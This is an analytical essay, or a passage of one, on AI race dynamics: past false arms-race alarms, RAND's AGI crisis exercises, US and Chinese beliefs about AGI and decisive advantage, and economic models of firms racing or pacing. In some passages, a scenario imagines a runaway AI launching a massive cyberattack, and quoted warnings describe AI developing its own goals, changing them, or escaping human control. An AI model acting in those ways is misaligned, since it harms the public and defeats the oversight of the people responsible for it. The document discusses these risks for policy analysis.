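The missile gap followed a bomber gap. From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up its own fleet to more than 2,500. Belfield writes that the Soviets had only 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956 and made just 93 in all.

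Soviet leaders made a similar mistake about germ warfare. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and he had its stocks destroyed. The Soviets assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty both countries signed in 1972. Partly for that reason, they violated it themselves and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nixon's announcement and the treaty did not change their belief, and by then many officials and scientists depended on the programme for their jobs.

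The weapons in these cases existed, but a few times governments pursued a technology that did not work or did not exist.

In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviets were flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, and Eisenhower told reporters he had no reliable evidence of such a bomber. The United States had been trying to build one since 1946, and supporters of the programme used the supposed Soviet lead to argue for more money. A reader of Belfield's essay points out that one of them was Carl Vinson, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, because it had little prospect of producing a useful aircraft, which would have been true whatever the Soviets were doing.

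In the 1960s, Soviet chemists reported a syrupy form of water called polywater. American laboratories began studying it in 1969 with money from the Pentagon, and the *Wall Street Journal* announced that the United States had closed the "polywater gap". Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories then found that the substance closely resembled sweat. It was ordinary water with impurities, as its leading Soviet champion, Boris Deryagin, had conceded by 1973. Felix Franks tells the story in *Polywater* (1981).

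Reports of a rival's work helped make the case for research on psychic spying in both the Soviet Union and the United States. French magazines claimed in 1959 and 1960 that the US Navy had sent telepathic messages to the submarine *Nautilus*. The Navy denied it, but the Leningrad physiologist Leonid Vasiliev used the story to argue for Soviet research and soon had a laboratory. Reports of Soviet work then helped persuade the CIA to pay for experiments in "remote viewing", or seeing distant places with the mind, from 1972. American agencies continued the research until 1995 and spent about $20 million. Mumford, Rose and Goslin, who evaluated it that year, found that nobody had used the results to guide an intelligence operation.

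Polywater and telepathy are the clearest evidence that states will compete for an advantage that does not exist, but states spent very little on them. Spending $20 million over 23 years is a reasonable bet for a superpower, even on an idea it thinks is almost certainly false. The nuclear-powered aircraft, which broke no law of physics, received fifty times as much. The atomic bomb received twice as much as the aircraft, in wartime dollars, once scientists were confident that it would work. In these few cases, at least, governments too readily believed claims about their rivals but spent more carefully when the technology was doubtful.

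### RAND's exercises on the day after AGI

RAND's Day After AGI exercises put several groups with different beliefs through the same invented crisis. That is a little closer to a controlled comparison than history allows, because historians cannot rerun 1939 with a different belief about Germany. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session.

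*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND runs the exercise. RAND invites 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, who need no preparation. They usually play senior members of the National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and is played in two turns. In each turn, an expert briefs the players, who discuss the options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later look for the judgements that most influenced it.

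RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times, which at the usual size would mean 60 to 96 players in total. In the first turn, the players learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

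In this scenario, Predd and colleagues found that players who expected a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice. Beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed America up. Those who put more weight on safety would have given up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

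Many players also wanted to know whether the claims were true. They asked for a government team that could quickly judge whether AGI gave a lasting advantage, and they doubted the technical assumptions behind both China's timetable and the company's announcement. They were more cautious than most American officials were in 1958, but they had nothing to lose by being cautious and weren't responsible for funding an air force.

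The exercises suggest that belief in an advantage causes aggressive advice, but they do not establish it, because hawkish players may have been more likely to hold that belief. The players also talked to each other, so the evidence is closer to six independent observations than to 60 or more. The published findings are patterns that analysts saw in the notes, and they do not include how large the differences were. A stronger test would brief half the groups that AGI confers a lasting lead and the other half that it does not.

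Two Moonshots also tells the players that China has begun to sprint. In 1942 and 1958, the Americans were wrong about whether their rival had done so. The exercise can therefore show how advisers might respond to a rival's entry, but not whether they would mistakenly believe that a rival had entered.

The players were also not representative of the people who would make the decision. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness".

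Robot Insurgency offers a useful comparison. Its game begins with a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker. Players who suspected China wanted to prepare for a possible war over Taiwan, while those who suspected a runaway AI wanted China's help. In the second turn, players learned that the attacker was a runaway AI, and in all four runs they thought cooperation with China was vital. Believing that China shared the danger changed their advice as much as believing that China was hostile.

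### Real races, and races that never started

Some of the races that governments feared were real, so a list of false alarms can make them look more gullible than they were. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it had one four years after the war. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority because he underestimated Soviet progress. In 1949, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists opposed building a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman overruled them. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952. The Soviets had been working on their own since the 1940s and tested one in 1953.

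Other states with a rival to fear have stayed out of an arms race or left one. Argentina and Brazil both had the technical ability to pursue nuclear weapons and distrusted each other for years, but neither built a bomb, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute such restraint to the nuclear powers' large and publicly known lead, which made racing futile, and to the risk of international retaliation. This fits the earlier point that entering a race makes sense only for an actor that could change who wins. But Argentina and Brazil could still have raced each other, and inspections let each check that the other was not doing so. Nixon went further and gave up biological weapons without waiting to verify that the Soviets had done the same.

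South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but it kept them secret, and its rivals did not know how far behind they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy with preventing a race. If they are right, the case supports the thesis that belief in an advantage drives a race, because South Africa's weapons provoked less competition than Soviet missiles that did not exist.

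It is hard to say how often states race by mistake. Stefan Schubert objected that Belfield's essay dwells on two cases that fit its lesson and mentions contrary ones only in passing. He wanted an overview of all the relevant cases. Belfield accepted that his essay could not show a general pattern and replied that he had meant it as a cautionary tale. He suspects that overestimates are more common, because defence officials' job is to worry about threats and arms makers profit when they do, but nobody seems to have counted. Counting would be difficult, because a government that considered racing and decided against it may leave only a few memos, while a mistaken race leaves archives and memoirs by people who regret it.

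Some of these mistaken races may still have been reasonable to enter. Another reader argued that the Manhattan Project was the right decision given what people knew, and Belfield agrees that it arguably was. A government that acts on every threat it rates at one in ten should expect nine false alarms for each real one, even if it judges the odds perfectly. This defence works fairly well for the German bomb, since people like Rotblat knew they were unsure. It works badly for the missile gap, because American intelligence had called hundreds of Soviet missiles almost certain. It also doesn't explain why the Americans kept going after they learned, in 1944 and again in 1961, that they were not behind.

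## What the United States and China believe about each other

American officials misjudged Germany in 1942 and the Soviet Union in 1958, and they could be misjudging China now. China plainly wants to lead the world in AI. People in Washington often conclude from this that it also wants AGI and expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage, but those are separate questions. The US government's view of what it is racing for has also changed from one administration to the next.

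### Washington's idea of the prize

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that can only advise Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It used the term to mean AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted the government to offer AI and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and give their orders priority. Few official American documents treat AGI so plainly as something to win.

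*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as a sign of growing demand for government involvement. It accepts that the companies could be right to expect a superintelligence that gives whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage, but adds that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is true, a crash programme without much better security would develop the technology for China as well as the United States.

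President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also describes a race, but its aims and measures would make sense even if AGI never arrived. It opens with the claim that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. The three officials who signed its introduction expect the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and to gain broadly in wealth and military strength. By Transformer's account, the plan relies on removing regulations, building data centres faster and having the government buy more AI, especially for the military.

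The Biden administration had come closer to treating AGI as decisive. In October 2022 it began restricting China's access to advanced chips, partly because officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate irreversibly, according to Transformer. The controls are better evidence of belief than a speech because they cost American companies sales. But the first controls came the month before ChatGPT was released, when few officials were thinking about AGI, and the administration also had more ordinary reasons to deny a military rival good chips.

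Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. Trump acted on that view in December 2025 by announcing that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, a decision Jake Sullivan called "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* observes that the critics' objection depends on superintelligence being close, and defends the sales by arguing that AI progress had levelled off. Progress has since sped up, so the same reasoning now favours the critics.

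American officials have warned in 2026 about the danger of falling behind. In June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that AI could create superpowers and that America was the superhero and China the supervillain (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had predicted that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage.

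On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested that same week that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. Selling older chips to a rival makes sense for a government that wants to stay ahead and make money, but it would be a strange risk for one that expected the race to end decisively within a few years.

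Trump and his officials now call AI of any kind "superintelligence", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains, so their use of the word no longer shows that they expect a machine far beyond human ability.

### Whether China wants to lead in AI

China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country would become a world leader in AI by 2030. Xi Jinping has twice chaired Politburo study sessions on AI. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who runs a government research institute, writes that the Party regards faster AI development as a strategic question for China. The article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately Grasping AI's Frontier and Competitive Landscape"), appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory.

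China also wants to lead in setting the rules. In July 2026 it launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026).

Few people dispute that China wants to lead in AI, but they disagree about what kind of lead it wants. The AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy, focuses on using AI across the economy and coping with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Cipher Brief adds that Americans often imagine a single state-directed effort, when many companies are in fact competing for customers. MiniMax, for example, earns about 70 per cent of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad.

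Chinese officials have their own grievance about technological containment. On 26 November 2026 Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, wrote in a Party newspaper that some countries were using technological superiority to contain their rivals. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he didn't name the countries but said their methods included disrupting supply chains and applying national laws abroad. He wanted China to depend less on foreign technology and to prepare for the worst. A country with those fears has good reason to invest heavily in AI, even if its leaders have never considered whether AGI would let anyone dominate the world.

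### Whether China wants AGI

The best official evidence of Beijing's view of AGI is one clause in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, and it could safely be read that way in 2017. But the new plan mentions general-purpose models separately, and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, concludes that the term now means AGI. Transformer reads the clause as cautious, because "explore" is not a commitment. Qian seems to agree in part. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" (slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything) and notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

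In her account, the interest in AGI comes from Chinese scientists rather than from the leadership. They describe their work in the language of official economic goals, and some of their ideas have reached the top. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi. Many of his colleagues also think that human-level intelligence requires a body. A robot would act and use the results to improve its own model. That would take far longer than the American plan of having AI write the code for better AI, but it would need fewer advanced chips and make more use of China's factories.

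Chinese company leaders are less guarded than their government. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Zhipu, also called Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic in this work.

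Some Chinese developers are already automating AI research without using the American term for it. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said that AI wrote 80 per cent of its new code. In September 2025 a state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian argues that automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI, so Americans who search Chinese documents for American terms will miss much of this work.

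The strongest objection to the claim that China believes in AGI is that it has committed too few resources to building it. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government also had not pooled the country's computing power, as any serious state programme would need to do. But a country can want AGI even if a shortage of chips and capital limits what it can do. The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's interest in deploying AI means China does not believe in AGI.

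Remarks by Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent, suggest a position between racing and indifference. In a January 2026 discussion translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that once somebody proves a method works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months and often run it more efficiently. He thinks China has too few people willing to bet on something unproven. The approach he describes is close to the "fast follower" strategy that Karl Mueller thought China might choose, though Yao describes it as a weakness he would like to correct.

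### Whether China expects a decisive advantage

There is little public evidence on whether China believes AI will give one country a decisive advantage. Its main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the balance of power over decades and did not let one country dictate to the rest. Chinese company leaders also seem not to believe in a decisive advantage. The impression of jacquesthibs is that they increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to reach human level and then improve slowly has less reason to think that the first to get there will dominate everyone else.

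In mid-November 2026, an article in *Qiushi* came closer to the American view, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article does not call for a slowdown, and others may read it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发 more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence.

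Americans such as Aschenbrenner expect an intelligence explosion to turn a small lead into a decisive one. A government that believed in such an explosion might draw the same conclusion, or it might conclude that nobody would control the result, so winning the race would bring no advantage. The *Qiushi* warning is closer to the second conclusion but does not rule out the first.

Other Chinese officials and experts disagree about the danger. In September, The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reported that China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, had warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences urged caution about superintelligence in an interview published in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). According to SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять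 развитие ИИ*, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that he would restrict only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals.

A state that expected a decisive advantage from AI would have good reason to hide that belief, so its absence from published plans proves little. Conduct is harder to disguise, and China lets its companies give away the weights of their best models, which would be odd if it expected those models to provide a decisive advantage. Even so, the officials in charge may think such an advantage possible but unlikely. A government that put the chance at 2 per cent would still devote most of its plans to areas such as factories and hospitals, where it would expect the benefits to be.

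### How talk of a race can make itself true

When Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about race rhetoric in 2018, they thought that the talk could do harm even without a race behind it, by encouraging people to cut corners on safety and by making conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that favoured cooperation. In later work Ó hÉigeartaigh has gone further. He calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" and warns that it could fulfil itself. That could happen in five steps:

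1. American companies and officials say that China is racing for AGI and that the winner will dominate.
2. Washington withholds chips, loosens regulation and announces that it wants dominance.
3. Chinese officials infer that well-informed Americans think AGI is a great prize, and that America means to keep it from them.
4. Chinese scientists who want AGI find it easier to get money, and those who want limits find it harder to get a hearing.
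5. Beijing puts more into AGI, and Americans cite this as proof that they were right.

Whether American talk can draw China into a race depends on which game the two sides are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race whatever the United States said. In a stag hunt, China's choice depends on how confident it is that the United States will hold back. In the version where a state must be 86 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, a Chinese government that was 90 per cent sure would hold back, but it would race if a few belligerent American speeches reduced its confidence to 80 per cent. American talk can also affect how large the Chinese think the prize is, and in RAND's model one side's belief in decisive advantage can be enough to make both speed up.

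The evidence is good for the first two steps, but there is only a hint of the third. Fu did not name the countries he accused of containing their rivals, though the methods he listed resemble American chip controls. The evidence for the fourth step is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

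The fifth step has the least support. China's plans moved from ignoring AGI to exploring it, but Qian attributes this to Chinese scientists' own ideas and to the shortage of chips. American export controls helped cause that shortage, so they may have influenced which route to AGI appeals to the Chinese more than whether they want AGI. The process has also been slow. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", but nine years later nobody has found one.

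American fears of losing an AI race date from China's 2017 announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Americans then made two assumptions, about AGI and about decisive advantage, that the announcement did not support.

### Who promoted the race, and whether they believed it

Altman was seeking billions of dollars from the government when he described the supposed Chinese project, and one official who looked into the matter concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer gives many later examples. In 2018, when senators were considering new rules for Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned them that America could fall behind Chinese competitors. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on AI safety testing paid for a website to tell voters that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission to the White House on the Action Plan mentions China more than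 30 times and in every proposal, including one to let AI companies train on copyrighted work.

Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million contract from the Pentagon in 2022.

Companies have also cited the need to beat China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China falls behind, while Nvidia wants to sell China more chips so that American technology prevails there. Since the same argument can support either policy, a company's use of it is weak evidence of what the company thinks China is doing.

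But people can profit from an idea and also believe it. Transformer, whose article is hostile to the race story, concedes that some of its advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. It also traces part of the story to people with no product to sell. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. (The foundation that is Transformer's main funder also paid for some of the think tanks that spread these ideas, as the article discloses.)

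A better test of sincerity is whether someone holds to a belief when it becomes inconvenient. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, that people might lose control of it, and that the whole industry should leave its "default path". Amodei has proposed pacing development even though his company is among the leaders. These statements suggest that both men sincerely expect extremely powerful AI, but they do not show that either was right about China.

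The advocates may be partly right about that too. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and Chinese companies are openly working on self-improving AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* agrees that the race matters more if superintelligence is possible, but argues that safety rules would affect the outcome so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt America. That is a fair reply to the companies that lobby against such rules, and it holds even if China is racing.

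### What Trump and Xi agreed

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Bessent said they agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Trump said the two would do "some joint guardrails". Xi called for the countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

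Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more kinds of military action, but it would be hard to check because software that only recommends a target can look just like software that chooses one.

The agreement also has no direct bearing on the race, because it covers how armies use AI rather than who builds the most powerful system first. Two governments that both expected AGI to be decisive could sign it without changing their plans. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the other Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that America would keep restricting advanced chips.

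The summit could change what each side believes the other fears. The *Qiushi* article and Chen's warning suggest that people around Xi are worried about losing control of AI. If Xi is too, China has its own reason to hold back, and Americans can trust its restraint a little more. So far there is no sign that they do. A few days later Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* ridiculed an American columnist for predicting that Beijing would get scared and clamp down on its own companies. The columnist had made the prediction to reassure American researchers who feared that slowing down would give China the lead.

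## Why firms enter and why they find it hard to slow down

The American researchers who worried about giving China the lead are employed by companies that are also racing each other. A company has less to gain from AGI than a state does, and much less to lose.

A firm's most obvious reason to enter the race is profit. It may also need to keep up to survive, because customers and investors can leave a developer whose models fall behind. And some founders want influence over how the technology turns out, which they would have little of outside the leading group. None of these motives requires a decisive strategic advantage, so an ordinary first-mover advantage is enough to bring a firm into the race.

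Bankruptcy limits a company's losses to what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth 100 can release a system that has a 90 per cent chance of earning it 50 and a 10 per cent chance of doing 2,000 worth of damage. The expected damage is 200 and the expected profit is 45. But the company can lose only 100, so its own expected loss is 10 and it comes out 35 ahead on average. In the entry condition, K for a company is therefore never more than the company's value, however many people a disaster would hurt. Executives who thought a disaster might kill them would have a personal reason to use a higher K.

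### A winner-takes-all contest

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) treat the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only one gets the prize. They find that only the most competitive teams take part. Because AGI is hard to build, they expected that there would never be very many teams.

A simpler textbook contest gives a feel for the result. Let each firm's chance of winning equal its share of everyone's spending. If n equal firms compete for a prize V, each one's best choice is to spend

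$$\frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

and each expects a profit of V/n². With a prize of 1,000:

| Firms | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| **3** | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| **4** | 188 | 750 | 63 |
| **5** | 160 | 800 | 40 |

If setting up a laboratory costs 50, four firms enter. If all the firms come to believe there is a 5 per cent chance that the prize is worth 20,000, the expected prize rises from 1,000 to 1,950. Six firms then enter instead of four, and each spends about 271 instead of 188, whether or not the larger prize exists.

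A bigger prize does not make entry worthwhile for a firm that is much less efficient than its rivals. If two firms are already competing, a third that needs twice as much money as either of them to make the same progress should stay out, even if setting up is free. This is true for a prize of any size, because a larger prize makes the first two firms spend more, enough to keep the third out.

Naudé and Dimitri also find that an intermediate prize, for achieving something short of AGI, makes it more likely that somebody will reach AGI. AI companies have had such a prize since ChatGPT's release, because they can sell each model while they build the next.

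In the textbook contest, each firm spends less as more rivals enter. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that a shared risk of catastrophe can reverse this. If a catastrophe would destroy every laboratory's business, each laboratory considers only its own share of the loss when it decides how fast to go. With more laboratories, each share is smaller, so each laboratory races harder.

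### What the founders wrote to each other

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. OpenAI was founded that December. Because Altman expected somebody to build AGI anyway, he did not see the danger of building it as a reason to stay out.

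Musk was afraid of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought the year before. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recorded his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Such a dictatorship is very close to what Bostrom meant by decisive strategic advantage, and both Musk and Altman had read his book.

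By 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had the same fear about Musk. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they told him the structure he was negotiating for could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control. He later left OpenAI and started a competing laboratory, now called SpaceXAI.

These emails are better evidence of belief than companies' speeches and submissions warning of China, because they were private and written before there was much money in AI. But Altman was addressing a possible donor who was known to worry about AI, and OpenAI chose which messages to publish when it was fighting Musk in court. OpenAI was founded on the belief that AGI was coming anyway, but the emails also show that its entry gave Google a reason to try harder. Altman told Musk that Google's DeepMind was about to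 make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the project.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has similar reasons for building something it considers dangerous. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too, which he calls a "race to the top". Amodei is also explicit about fearing someone else's advantage. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies".

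Anthropic's strategy works only if it stays near the front, because other companies won't copy the safety practices of one that is falling behind. Sincere worry about AI therefore gives Anthropic the same reason to keep up as a desire for profit would, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September because he thought AI companies were putting competition before safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

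### Spending before knowing whether it will work

Mark Zuckerberg has made the clearest case for spending on AI despite an uncertain payoff. In September 2025 he said that an AI bubble was "quite possible" and that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars. But he thought moving too slowly was riskier, because superintelligence might arrive sooner than people expected (Storyboard18, *Mark Zuckerberg says spending billions on AI is safer than risking delay*, 2025). *Google CEO says the “risk of under-investing in AI is dramatically greater”* reports the same comparison from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In February 2026 he was still defending the spending against talk of a bubble (Nolan, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense*, 2026).

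By Zuckerberg's argument, if being left behind would cost Meta $1.5 trillion, the company should spend $200 billion to prevent that once the chance of it happening is above about 13 per cent, even if the money achieves nothing else. The argument therefore doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A state that thinks its survival is at stake can act on a much smaller chance, because it has more to lose.

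He seems to have meant it. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* describes a podcast from October 2026 in which he recalled asking Alexandr Wang, his chief AI officer, whether he was sure about a cheque for "$100 billion or $200 billion". Wang offered only a "vibe report" and said it was "not clear at all" that the plan would succeed. Meta went ahead even though its finance chief, Susan Li, warned them more than once that failure would be enormously expensive.

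Five companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. The latest total was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, which took the figures from company filings. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Without Oracle, and on a slightly different measure, the total for 2026 could reach $740 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Bank of America thinks the big data-centre companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

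Many investors disagree with the executives. In Bank of America's November survey, 16 per cent of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 per cent after its latest results. Zuckerberg can ignore such complaints because he controls most of Meta's votes. As he has pointed out, OpenAI and Anthropic have less freedom because they rely on outside money to pay for computing. A developer that has raised money by promising rapid growth may not be able to raise more if it announces a slowdown.

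Much of this spending meets ordinary demand. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39 per cent in a year and Microsoft's by 48 per cent. The finance professor Jessica Wachter, quoted in Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*, thinks the money already invested isn't especially risky, since people are clearly willing to pay for the models. Meta's decision is stronger evidence for the long-odds reading because its leaders committed the money before they knew whether they could build a competitive model. But Zuckerberg feared being left behind in business, and did not say that a rival would rule the world.

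### When self-interested firms slow down

Some of the same companies now say they would like to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government telling them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Meanwhile safety, meaning alignment research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can strike at a rate λ, which may rise with the distance, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for ever. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns

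$$e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}$$

so its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The model assumes that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more as AI improves.

The simplest case has two firms level with each other on the safety threshold, and a λ that stays the same however far above it they go. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they may lose everything. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow only at g(α − β), without any danger. With δ as the rate at which the firms discount future profits, the two policies are worth

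$$\text{Pacing} = \frac{1}{\delta - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad \text{Racing} = \frac{1}{\delta + \lambda - (\alpha-\beta)}$$

Both firms do better by pacing together when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). Below that threshold, racing is better even for the two firms jointly, and no promise to hold back would last, because either firm can secure at least the value of a mutual race by racing alone.

Above the lower cutoff, both firms would rather pace, but each must still decide what to do if it expects the other to race. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the full rate α and gets no relief from its rival, which is still advancing. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only at a higher λ, above (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt.

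With α at 2, β at 1, δ at 3 and g at one half, which are values from one of the paper's illustrations, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Rate of disaster (λ) | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| **0.9** | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| **1.2** | 0.40 | 0.31 | Always racing is ruled out |

(λ is a rate per period, so it can be above 1.)

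In the paper's example from the middle range, where danger rises with distance, a firm with a small lead gets about 0.345 by racing. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, it gets about 0.340. The difference is tiny, but enough to keep a firm racing if it expects its rival to keep racing.

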